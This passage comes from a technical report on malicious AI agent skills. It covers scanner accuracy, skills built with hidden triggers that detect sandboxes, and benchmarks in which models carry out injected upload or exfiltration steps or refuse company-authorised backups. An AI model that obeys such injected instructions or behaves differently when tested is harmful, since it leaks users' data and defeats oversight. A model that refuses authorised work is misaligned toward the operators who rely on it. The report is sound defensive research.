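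The accuracy of the alarms also differed between registries. On ClawHub, 230 of 252 alarms were correct, compared with 25 of 97 on Skills Directory, a catalogue of similar size. ClawHub had about nine times as many confirmed malicious skills and fewer false alarms.

### Why honest skills look suspicious

Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain a script that could easily be mistaken for malware. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, a June 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the script gets around a restriction in some sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach). The skills use LibreOffice, a free office suite that normally communicates with other programs through a type of local connection that these sandboxes block. The script makes LibreOffice load a custom library, which it can build from code stored in the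 script itself.

Malware often loads its own code into another program the same way. Trail of Bits finds it hard to imagine anything more suspicious in a skill, but thinks the script is probably there because Anthropic's hosted agent runs in such a sandbox. A pattern rule in Cisco's scanner rated the script a medium risk, and the scanner's language model rated it low. A reviewer has to know where the skill will run to judge the script, since the workaround makes sense in that sandbox but would be odd on an ordinary laptop.

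Workloft, the company with the nightly hash check, had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report running SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 alerts rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven pointed to real weaknesses, such as old skills with instructions to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms. Some flagged skills contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" only in a warning not to obey it.

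Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own. SkillSpector caught nine when they blocked anything with a high or critical alert, but that rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Four of the ten would have passed under the scanner's default risk score. They now treat a block as a request for someone to read the skill.

Counting alerts doesn't separate honest skills from malicious ones either. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, a large set of general malware rules produced an average of 106 alerts for each honest skill and 60 for each malicious one.

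### Curated collections and layered scanning

Trail of Bits got its test skills past several leading scanners, including the ones ClawHub and skills.sh use. It concludes that organisations should not rely on scanners to decide what to trust, and advises against public marketplaces for any agent that does sensitive work. It recommends curated collections, where known people choose the skills and control every update.

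Its main argument is that an attacker can test a skill against a published scanner as many times as necessary before releasing it. Because language models are expensive to run, scanner makers are also tempted to use a weaker model or show it only part of each skill. Some instructions are harmless in one company but dangerous in another, and a scanner that sees only the files can't determine which case applies.

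Scanner makers favour several layers of checks, each meant to catch what the others miss. NVIDIA recommends fast rules that flag suspicious text and risky software libraries, plus an optional language model that compares a skill's stated behaviour with its code. *SkillScan* adds a third layer, which runs the skill in a sandbox, and claims that this layer "catches everything else". Guo and colleagues gave SkillScan a low score, but the score covers only its rules, so it doesn't test that claim.

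Truong-Le and colleagues provide better evidence for combining checks. A language model that read only the skill's content caught 68% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 honest ones. When it also received the results of pattern rules and a sandbox run, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged five of the honest ones. But the test did not cover the situation that concerns Trail of Bits, in which attackers adjust their skills after seeing the scanner's verdict.

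Curation can also fail, because it depends on the reviewers. The maintainers of a popular marketplace repository reviewed AIR's `brand-landingpage` and accepted it. Trail of Bits has a stake in curation because it publishes its own collection. It accepts that better scanners would help a little, and it contributed improvements to Cisco's.

Most companies can use both human review and a scanner. Trusted reviewers should decide which skills employees may install, and a scanner can flag the lines for them to read first. In a collection of a hundred skills, false alarms take little time to check. A clean scan should not count as approval, because an attacker may have written the skill to pass.

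### Scanning quarterly-report

A scanner like *MalSkills* could trace the sales figures through the finished report to the upload in `backup.py`. A language model might also flag that the description doesn't mention the upload. NVIDIA recommends fixing such a mismatch by rewriting the description or changing the code. Northgate could add "and backs it up to the company server" to the description, which might clear the warning while the reports still went to the same address. The warning is useful mainly because it leads the reviewer to that address, but the reviewer still has to find out who owns it.

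## Testing for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Scanning a skill's files gives a reviewer some idea of what it might do, and running it shows what it does on that occasion. But a malicious quarterly-report skill could upload to the right backup server for most of the year, and to an attacker's server in the week when the board's figures are ready. A tester who has some idea of what the condition depends on has a good chance of triggering the malicious behaviour, but random inputs can miss it even after hundreds of runs.

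### A formal model of triggers

A trigger is a condition under which hidden behaviour appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an agent with a trigger as switching between two policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each possible action.

```text
p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)  =  p_mal(a | x, e, m, h)      if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
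                        p_benign(a | x, e, m, h)   if T(x, e, m, h) = 0
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | An output or action | Uploading a file |
| *x* | The current request | "Write the quarterly report" |
| *e* | The environment, including documents and tool descriptions | The sales spreadsheet |
| *m* | Stored memory or configuration | A note from an earlier session |
| *h* | The agent software's state and rules, including its skills | Claude Code with quarterly-report installed |
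| *θ* | The language model's parameters | The model that Claude Code is using |
| *p_θ* | The policy the whole system follows | |
| *p_mal*, *p_benign* | The malicious policy and the normal one | |
| *T* | The trigger predicate, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't | "The quarter ends this week" |

The attacker wants the harmful action to succeed whenever *T* = 1 and the agent to stay useful whenever *T* = 0. The attacker also wants few accidental activations, since any of them could expose the attack.

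The condition can be something ordinary rather than a strange code word. Matsuoka's list includes dates, organisations, ordinary combinations of technical terms, the name of a connected tool, and facts that build up over several messages. Many of these come from the software around the model, so a skill that behaves well in one agent may behave differently in another. A skill could also write a rule into the agent's memory that takes effect a week later, and a tester who starts every run with an empty memory would never see that effect.

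### Conditions in text, code and bundled models

A skill's author can put the condition in SKILL.md, in a script, or in a small machine-learning model that comes with the skill. Researchers have built and measured an attack of each kind.

In *ELASTICBACK*, Sui, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who publishes one altered skill. An instruction in the skill's text makes the agent run a harmful script only if the user's request contains a certain innocent-looking phrase. The attacker can't see users' requests or change the model, but gets the phrase into requests through material the skill controls, such as its example prompts.

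The team altered 50 skills from ClawHub for each of three goals: stealing secrets, running unauthorised code and changing the skill's results. They ran the skills in Claude Code with four models, and gave each skill one request with the trigger phrase and one without. On average, the script ran for 89% of the triggered requests and 6% of the ordinary ones. Success at ordinary tasks fell by 3 percentage points. Nearly all the accidental activations came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran the script for 20% to 24% of ordinary requests and only 72% to 76% of triggered ones. The other three models ran it for at most 2% of ordinary requests.

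Sui and colleagues also tried a monitor that runs each skill on ordinary requests and raises an alarm if the script starts. It missed 98% to 100% of the altered skills. These figures exactly match what one ordinary request per skill would give on the model they used, so the monitor may have tested each skill only once. When the team tried 20 other tasks with each skill, the script ran for 12% to 16% of requests without the phrase. If those accidental runs were spread evenly over the skills, 20 ordinary requests would expose an altered skill more than 90% of the time. Extra requests would help less if the runs came from a few badly made skills.

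In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) hid a harmful program in a skill's scripts. Their attacker publishes useful skills and can then influence the agent only through the requests it receives. In the main test, an agent received clinical questions in plain English and answered them by writing and running queries on a database of health records. Some questions contained a trigger phrase. Across nine models, the rate at which the hidden program ran on triggered questions was lowest with Qwen3-VL (26.7%) and highest with GPT-5.2 (97.2%). The other seven models ranged from 54% to 75%.

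A user who judged these skills by their usefulness would probably have kept them. With the altered skills, GPT-5.2 answered 89.3% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 73.0% without any skills, and accuracy rose for seven of the nine models. The answers to triggered questions also looked normal, because the hidden program ran separately. Triggered runs used slightly more tool calls, but the number was still normal for a difficult question. A tester therefore has to watch files, processes and network connections as well as the answer.

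Feng and colleagues have released more than 3,000 altered skills, made from 1,200 popular ones, for testing defences. They gave about 500 skills to two language models that screen for unsafe content. One model rated 98.2% of the altered skills safe and the other 99.4%, and both rated harmless skills safe at nearly the same rates.

*BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts the condition in a classifier, a small model that sorts inputs into categories. A legitimate skill might use one to sort incoming emails. The attacker trains the classifier before publishing the skill, so that a certain combination of ordinary settings in a request triggers hidden behaviour. Reviewers can't see the condition by reading the classifier's file, because it contains only numbers.

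The tests covered 13 skills, eight with a trigger and five without one as controls. The researchers used 396 triggered requests and 571 others, including near misses that met all but one of a trigger's conditions. They built a version of the classifier from each of eight models, which had between 494 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The average success rate over the eight skills with triggers ranged from 97.5% to 99.5%, depending on the model. In the results reported for individual skills, at most 4.2% of the other requests took the hidden path. Triggers made of two or three settings worked best. A single setting was too easy to confuse with a near miss, and the classifiers learned combinations of four or more less reliably.

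Tie and colleagues used a simulated agent and a hidden action that only wrote a marker file. They tested no defences, but one follows from the design. The classifier hides the condition, while the action is in another part of the skill. A tester can therefore replace the classifier's output with each possible value and watch what the skill does. With two possible outputs, this takes two runs. It wouldn't work for a bundled model that writes text or commands freely, which is a good reason to refuse such a model unless the skill needs it.

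All three studies used triggers in the request, *x*. They don't show how well an attack would work if it were triggered by a date, a particular computer or a stored memory. Real malicious skills do contain conditional triggers, which made up 18.4% of the undocumented features that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in their 157 confirmed malicious skills.

### Running a skill in a sandbox

A tester can run an untrusted skill in a sandbox that holds only fake documents, passwords and keys. Monitoring programs record which files the skill opens or changes, which programs it starts and which servers it tries to reach. If a fake key that the task doesn't need appears in outgoing traffic, that is strong evidence of theft. Encryption can hide the key, so SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that Liu, Hsu and colleagues used, decrypts the traffic before inspecting it.

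The tester gives the agent a task that fits the skill's description, then repeats it with changes. For a reporting skill, the tester could set the clock to the last day of a quarter, log in as an accountant and then as an administrator, and change the company's name and the wording of the request. Some runs should keep the agent's memory from earlier ones. When Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked their results, they found attacks they had missed, all of which needed more than one session.

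That study ran each skill three to five times, with inputs that a language model wrote to be typical, unusual or hostile. Guo and colleagues allowed up to six minutes per run, instead of one, when they checked that the attacks in their benchmark worked. They confirmed 94.5% of the attacks generated in code, but only 75.8% of those written as instructions. Some of the instructions may have failed, but an instruction that changes the agent's answer also leaves no trace in the record of files and connections, so a language model had to judge the answer.

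Testers don't always need to let a harmful step finish. Truong-Le and colleagues told the agent in their sandbox to skip dangerous steps and record what it had skipped and why. They treated the agent's statements with caution, because an agent may write that it refused to send a password when the skill contained no such instruction. When they combined checks, this sandbox evidence accounted for most of the improvement, raising the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, from 0.70 to 0.85. Adding pattern rules raised it only to 0.89.

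An agent may also open a sensitive file on its own initiative, so the tester needs to know what the agent would have done without the skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison. The tool first lists the files, servers and actions that the advertised task requires, called a capability contract. It then checks the skill's files for suspicious behaviour that might go beyond the contract, and plans a test for each case.

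Each test consists of four runs from matching starting points. Two use an ordinary environment, one with the skill and one without. The other two add whatever the suspected behaviour seems to need, such as a decoy password file. SkillSentry ignores any effect that also occurs without the skill. It marks the skill as unsafe only if a remaining effect was completed, can be traced to the skill's files and falls outside the contract. If it can't reach the behaviour being tested, it reports the case as unresolved.

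On two benchmarks, the tool caught 96.1% and 94.7% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% and 2.3% of harmless ones. Without the skill's files to guide the tests, it caught only 8% and 4%. These percentages would match two and one out of 25, so the sample may have been small, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. Leaving out the runs without the skill raised the average false-alarm rate from 3.2% to 10%.

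In one case, the documentation for the `oura-briefing` skill stated that its clean-up script would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A scanner based on a language model accepted this statement. When SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming anything, the script deleted them. Another skill, Mission Control, was described as a read-only dashboard, but its set-up script made a shared folder writable by every user of the computer. Careless programming could explain either behaviour, but a company still has reason to reject both skills because they don't match their descriptions.

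On one benchmark, SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill and used nearly 190,000 tokens of model input, while the simplest scanners took two to four seconds. Running SkillSentry is affordable for a company with a hundred skills but expensive for a registry with a million.

A skill can also check whether it is running in a sandbox. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that attackers may recognise Docker, the software they used to isolate skills, from its files or timing, and withhold the malicious behaviour. *T* is then 0 in every test, however many the tester runs. A sandbox that looks like an employee's computer, with the usual programs and some old files, is harder to recognise.

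### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a skill 300 times and sees nothing wrong. If the skill misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of runs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

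A skill that misbehaves in just under 1% of runs could still do a lot of harm. If 10,000 people each used it once a day, it would misbehave almost 100 times a day. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker who wants one bank's figures can choose a condition that only that bank meets, and 300 runs with other companies' names would not trigger it.

Random testing is much less likely to find a trigger that depends on a combination of settings. Suppose a request has several settings with ten possible values each, and the trigger requires one particular value in each of three settings. A random run then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of activating the trigger, and the chance that 300 runs all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

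| Settings in the trigger | Chance that one run meets it | Chance that 300 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | Almost zero | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

Random testing starts to fail when a trigger depends on two or three settings, and these were the triggers that worked best for Tie and colleagues. At a minute per run, 2,995 random runs take about 50 hours. Trying all 1,000 combinations in order takes about 17 hours and is certain to include the right one if the tester has chosen the right settings and values.

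Even when a test meets the trigger conditions, the attack may not work on the first attempt. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the hidden program ran for 64% of triggered questions with the median model, so the tester should repeat each combination. At a 64% rate, 300 random runs would miss a three-setting trigger about 82% of the time.

Reading the files can save most of this work. If a script compares the date with 30 September, the tester can set the clock to that day and may need only a few runs. It is better to keep random runs for conditions that nobody has found by reading.

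### When a condition is legitimate

The behaviour of honest skills can also depend on conditions. A reporting skill might add annual totals after the fourth quarter, leave out salaries when the user isn't in the finance department, or write decimals with a comma in Germany. To judge such a condition, a reviewer has to compare what the skill does when the condition is true and when it is false, and ask whether the task needs the difference. A new page layout at the end of the year needs little explanation, but if the date changes which server receives the report, the publisher should have to say why. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a reporting skill to check whether it is in a sandbox.

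Publishers could make this easier by declaring their conditions. The Agent Skills standard has no field for them, but an author could put a short table in the skill's folder:

| The skill checks | Condition | What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The fourth quarter has just ended | The report includes annual totals | Set the date to 15 January |
| User's department | Not finance | The report leaves out salaries | Log in as a sales employee |

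The publisher would also list every file location and server that the skill may use under any condition. A tester could run each declared case and treat the use of any unlisted location or server as a breach, whatever triggered it. A scanner could look for conditions missing from the table, for example by finding a script that reads the computer's name when the publisher has declared only the date and department. If the skill includes a classifier, the publisher should list its possible outputs so that the tester can force each one.

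A declaration of a skill's triggers makes an undeclared one easier to act on. Without a declaration, a publisher can say that an odd date check was an ordinary feature nobody thought to mention. The declaration can't prove that the skill has no other triggers, because a dishonest publisher would leave its trigger out of the table.

A testing company could sign its results as an attestation, and a platform might require one before giving a skill wider permissions. The attestation should give the skill's hash, the agent and the model, and list the dates, users and inputs that the company tested. The model matters because the same attack can work 27% of the time with one model and 97% with another.

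### Testing quarterly-report

One sandbox run with invented sales figures should reveal Northgate's upload, because the instruction in SKILL.md is unconditional. If a matching run without the skill produces a report but no upload, the tester can attribute the upload to the skill. To check whether the destination ever changes, the tester should read `backup.py` for anything that selects an address, then repeat the run at the end of a quarter, under different company names and with an administrator's account. If every run uses the same address, the tester can record that address and the conditions tried, but can't rule out a different address for a customer whose name wasn't tested.

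## Deciding whether an instruction has the authority it claims

A tester can find out which server receives Northgate's reports, but not whether the customer wants them sent there. The upload is legitimate if the user's organisation runs the server and requires the backup, and otherwise it is theft. Telling the model what the organisation has authorised has limited benefit. In tests published in February 2026, most models still followed many instructions their operators had forbidden, and one refused nearly every instruction its operator had approved.

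### Authenticity, entitlement and scope

An instruction in a skill has authority over an agent only if it meets three conditions. The text must be authentic, meaning it came unaltered from the author it names. The author must be entitled to direct this agent. And the instruction must fall within the task the user delegated.

| Condition | What to ask about quarterly-report | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
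| Authenticity | Did Northgate write the upload line? | Signature and provenance |
| Entitlement | May Northgate decide where this customer's files go? | A contract, or a decision by someone at the company with the power to make it |
| Scope | Is an upload part of the job the user asked for? | The user's request and the company's rules |

An instruction can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. A forged memo from the finance director isn't authentic, even if the real director could have given the order. A supplier may send a genuine email telling the agent to pay its invoice first, but the supplier isn't entitled to decide which invoices the company pays first. If the company's IT department tells the agent to back up sales reports, that instruction doesn't cover uploading an employee's private tax return.

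*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates whether a skill is meant to cause harm from what authority installing it grants. The paper uses "authority" to mean the standing to direct the agent from then on without confirmation of each action. A skill that isn't malicious can still have much more of this authority than its task needs.

The scope of a skill's authority is hard to settle in advance because so much of a skill is prose. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of a clean-up skill. Its script only lists files that nobody has updated for over a year, but its instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. The user has authorised a clean-up, but the agent deletes whichever files it judges to be unused at the time. Installing the skill also creates a standing authorisation, so the same vague instruction applies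 to later tasks.

The right scope for a skill can change from one task to the next. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which a skill could overstep its privileges on one task but not on another. For example, an agent has to read the salary file to write a payroll report but not to write a sales summary.

### How models rank instructions by source

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. In 2024 a team at OpenAI led by Eric Wallace published a training method called the instruction hierarchy. It ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from tools. In some training examples these conflict, as they would if the developer told the model to keep a password secret and a web page contained an instruction to reveal it. The model learns to disregard the lower-ranked instruction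 in such cases and to follow both when they are compatible.

The instruction hierarchy suits web pages and emails better than skills. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes tool outputs contain no instructions. But an agent often opens SKILL.md with its file-reading tool, so the skill arrives as tool output. A model that applied the hierarchy strictly would ignore every skill it read this way.

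OpenAI now sets out its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user an authority level, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. The 2025 *Model Spec* gave attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, though a user or developer could delegate some to them. The spec also listed malicious instructions hidden in a website among the risks that the ranking should reduce.

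The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and asks models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in practice, so tool output probably still has no authority of its own. KIberblick also notes that OpenAI acknowledges its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

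Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal for its Claude models: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though the ranking isn't strict. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, whether the user supplied them or Claude fetched them. Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. For example, if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take note of them and then decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

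Anthropic also says that if text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and nothing verifies it, Claude should trust it only as much as it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious. A skill that forbids uploads therefore needs less proof of authority than one that requires them.

### A stranger's text that the user installed

Anthropic's discussion of principals does not mention skills, which fit its categories badly. Northgate isn't a principal and SKILL.md is a document, so under those categories the file's instructions should count only as information. But the user installed quarterly-report for the agent to follow, so ignoring it would mean ignoring the user.

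One way to resolve this is to treat the installation as the user's instruction to work by Northgate's method. Northgate's instructions then have only the authority the user gave them, which is limited to building reports. The agent should use Northgate's page layout without further proof, but an upload to an outside server needs support from the user or the company. OpenAI's provision for delegated authority leads to a similar result.

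Most agents don't limit a skill's authority this way. Li and colleagues find that a single approval gives a skill's instructions the same authority as the operator's, and that the approval persists. The software around the model can contribute to this. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent OpenClaw has standing instructions to read the matching SKILL.md and follow it. These trusted instructions therefore direct the model to follow text that their author has never seen. The paper also reports 104 flaws in 11 agents that could let skill text cause harm, only 33 of which still worked when the text arrived as a direct prompt.

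Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority, but someone without that authority directs how it acts. The attacker doesn't need to break into the backup system or steal a password if the agent already has permission to send files.

### Skill-Inject

Schmotz and colleagues built the Skill-Inject benchmark to test whether agents can tell authorised instructions from unauthorised ones. They added instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills. Thirty of these injections were obvious, meaning no agent should ever carry them out. One, labelled as an encryption procedure, instructed the agent to lock the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals.

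Another 41 were contextual, meaning they could be proper or harmful depending on the company's rules. One told the agent to back up a presentation to "our central server" after any change, an instruction almost identical to Northgate's upload line.

The researchers ran each contextual injection under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no relevant policy. In the second, the agent's standing instructions authorised the injected step, so the agent should have carried it out. In the third, the standing instructions prohibited the step, so carrying it out was a security failure. The researchers put these standing instructions at the highest level of authority each agent offered. A separate language model then used the agent's output, files and command history to judge whether the agent had performed the injected step and finished the user's task.

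The table shows how often each model performed the injected step. The last column gives each model's lowest and highest completion rates for the users' tasks across the three conditions.

| Model | Step authorised | Step prohibited | Difference (points) | No policy | Users' tasks finished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 | 57.6% | 83.1–89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 | 67.6% | 93.5–95.9% |
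| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53.2% | 25.9% | 27.3 | 59.7% | 77.9–90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 | 46.0% | 89.6–94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 | 36.7% | 81.6–83.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.8 | 64.7% | 85.7–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% | 41.0% | 17.3 | 37.4% | 70.7–79.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 | 30.2% | 89.6–96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 2.9% | 9.3 | 8.6% | 64.8–70.1% |
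| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 | 32.4% | 81.8–87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 | 26.6% | 85.7–96.1% |

An ideal agent would perform every authorised step and no prohibited ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. The largest difference in the table is 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash performed the steps less often when they were prohibited. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 performed few prohibited steps and still finished most of the users' tasks. Haiku 4.5 performed the fewest, but it finished the fewest tasks, so some of its apparent caution may be a lack of ability.

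Authorisation raised the rate for seven models and lowered it for four. Opus 4.5 even carried out an authorised step less often than a prohibited one. In one recorded answer, it noted that the authorisation and the skill gave the same upload address, and it called the authorisation a "System Prompt Injection Attempt". On another task, it created the code repository that the user wanted but refused to run the skill's backup script. Schmotz and colleagues think that trying to make the model trust the step made it more suspicious. They tried several other ways of introducing and closing the statement, but none reliably changed the result.

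Opus had some reason to be suspicious. The upload address belonged to a general hosting service, and the statement began with a warning that some actions "may seem ambiguous" and ended with an order to comply. A real company's policy might look less like a trick. But a company can't rely on an agent that disobeys its genuine rules because an attacker could have written something similar.

The prohibitions could also have been clearer. In the backup example, the policy banned transfers to "unapproved destinations" without listing the approved ones, so the model still had to guess whether the skill's server was among them. Naming the company's real server in the policy would test more fairly whether the model can follow it.

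In a single run, between 8.5% (Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the obvious injections succeeded, although they should have been easier to reject because no company policy could justify them. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of them, compared with 32.4% of contextual injections without a policy. A model may treat an outrageous instruction as routine when it appears in a list of good practices. When the researchers tried each injection at five positions in the file, at least one position worked for 61.1% of the injections with GPT-5.2-Codex and 19.4% with Opus 4.5. Changing the user's request had little effect.

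Adding a sentence to a skill's description can partly cancel a prohibition, because the description has a privileged position beside the company's own rules in the standing instructions. Such an addition raised the average rate at which three models carried out prohibited steps from 26.1% to 43.7%. Moving a contextual injection from the text of SKILL.md into a script raised its success rate from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the model ran the script without reading it.

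The exact percentages are uncertain. For Haiku 4.5 without a policy, Schmotz and colleagues give a rate of 41% in their discussion but 8.6% in their full results, and they don't explain the difference.

### AgentTrap

An agent that does no harm may have recognised an attack, or it may never have reached the malicious step. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counts these cases separately. Its benchmark has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones, each starting with an ordinary request such as editing a document. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular legitimate skills.

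A run counts as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and then refused or safely contained it. The researchers tested every model with a minimal set of tools, and some also inside ordinary agent software. They consider their OpenClaw runs unreliable, so the table omits those runs. Its "missed" column includes both runs in which the attack never started and runs that left no evidence of an attack.

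| Model | Software | Followed | Blocked | Missed | Unclear |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
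| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | Minimal tools | 48 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal tools | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that blocked more than ten attacks. With Claude Code it blocked nearly twice as many as with minimal tools, but it also followed nearly twice as many. Of the runs that ended in either a block or a successful attack, Sonnet blocked 64% with minimal tools and 63% with Claude Code. Claude Code therefore seems to have led Sonnet to encounter more of the attacks without making it any better at recognising them. Claude Code would have looked less safe than minimal tools if the evaluation had reported only successful attacks, and safer if it had reported only blocks.

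Zhuang and colleagues also gave Claude Code the saved preferences and memory of an imaginary software developer. Sonnet then blocked 52 attacks, down from 56. They see this as evidence that a user's own files affect security, but a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

Agents were best at resisting attacks that looked malicious, such as hidden text or instructions to bypass safety rules. They did worst when a skill changed system files, agent settings or connections to outside services, because these steps resemble ordinary setup.

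Sonnet with minimal tools wrongly refused five of the 50 harmless tasks, and none of the other set-ups refused any. These results don't show that the agents would accept every legitimate instruction, because the researchers made the tasks harmless by removing the malicious side effects altogether, which left no authorised upload for an agent to refuse. An agent with the habits of Opus 4.5 could pass this part of the test and still refuse every backup its company required.

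AI companies have since replaced many of the models in both benchmarks, so the rates for today's agents may be quite different.

### Signed instructions

A company could use its own key to sign each skill it has reviewed, and set its agents to load only skills with that signature. The publisher's signature ties the text to Northgate, and the company's would also show that someone with authority over the agent had approved the skill.

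But a signature covers the words of an instruction, not the circumstances in which an agent follows it. The company might approve quarterly-report for sales figures, and an employee might then work on a confidential merger in the same session. The upload line could still be in the model's context, and its signature would still be valid. A reviewer also can't approve only part of a skill by signing the whole. If the reviewer likes the layout but not the upload, someone has to remove the upload line before signing.

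The model can't verify a signature by reading it, so the agent's software has to check it before the text enters the context. If the software reports the result only by adding a sentence that the company signed the skill, an attacker can write the same sentence. The company also has to decide who may use its key, since an intern's signature would look the same as one made by the head of security.

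### Authenticated delegation

Instead of approving a skill's text, a user or company can issue a signed record of what the agent may do on its behalf. The record might look like this:

```text
issued by     finance department
agent         reporting agent
task          quarterly sales report
may send to   backup.customer.example
limit         one PDF, 20 MB
expires       6 November 2026, 18:00
```

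*RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a design in which the host (the software that runs the agent) fixes a delivery contract before each run. The contract specifies the recipient, a check that the delivered file must pass, and a limit on the total amount the agent may send. The attacker can write anything in the skill but can't change the contract. If the skill names a different recipient, nobody has delegated the authority to send anything to that recipient.

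Software has to check the record before the file leaves the company. The company's real backup server could refuse files that arrive without a valid record, but an attacker's server would accept them.

A malicious skill can also do harm within the limits. For example, it could put false sales figures in the PDF and send it to the approved server. The record authorises the delivery but doesn't guarantee that the contents are right.

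Someone also has to set the limits correctly. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a study, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't need. An agent that drafts its own record could make both mistakes, and an employee in a hurry may approve a broad record. Employees also can't delegate authority they don't have. If company rules forbid a sales assistant from sending figures outside the firm, the assistant's approval doesn't entitle the agent to send them.

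### Separate channels for trusted text

Several defences mark outside text or train the model to ignore any instructions in it. Schmotz and colleagues argue that these methods can't protect against malicious skills, because a skill is meant to contain instructions. Putting SKILL.md in the trusted channel gives the attacker's upload line authority, while putting it in the data channel makes the agent ignore an honest author's instructions as well as an attacker's.

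A developer could create an intermediate channel for skills. Instructions from that channel could tell the model how to do the current task, but could not add a recipient, change the agent's settings or override the user. This fits the idea of borrowed authority well. But if only the model enforces the rule, it may fail often, as an explicit prohibition did with the models tested in Skill-Inject.

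Stricter designs take enforcement away from the model. The agent plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and a program then holds it to the plan. Schmotz and colleagues point out that skills break this arrangement because they exist to supply steps that the user didn't mention. A company could let reviewed skills contribute to the plan, but it would then depend on the review to catch the upload line.

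### Checking claims against company policy

"The company backup server" is a claim that software can check if the company has written down which servers it uses. The IT department might keep a file like this:

```yaml
backup_servers:
  - address: backup.customer.example
    owner: IT department
    may_receive: sales reports
    required_for: quarterly reports
```

Before the agent uploads a report, its software looks up the exact address in this file and ignores the name the skill gives the server. If the entry matches, the upload has the company's authority, whether or not Northgate was entitled to ask for it.

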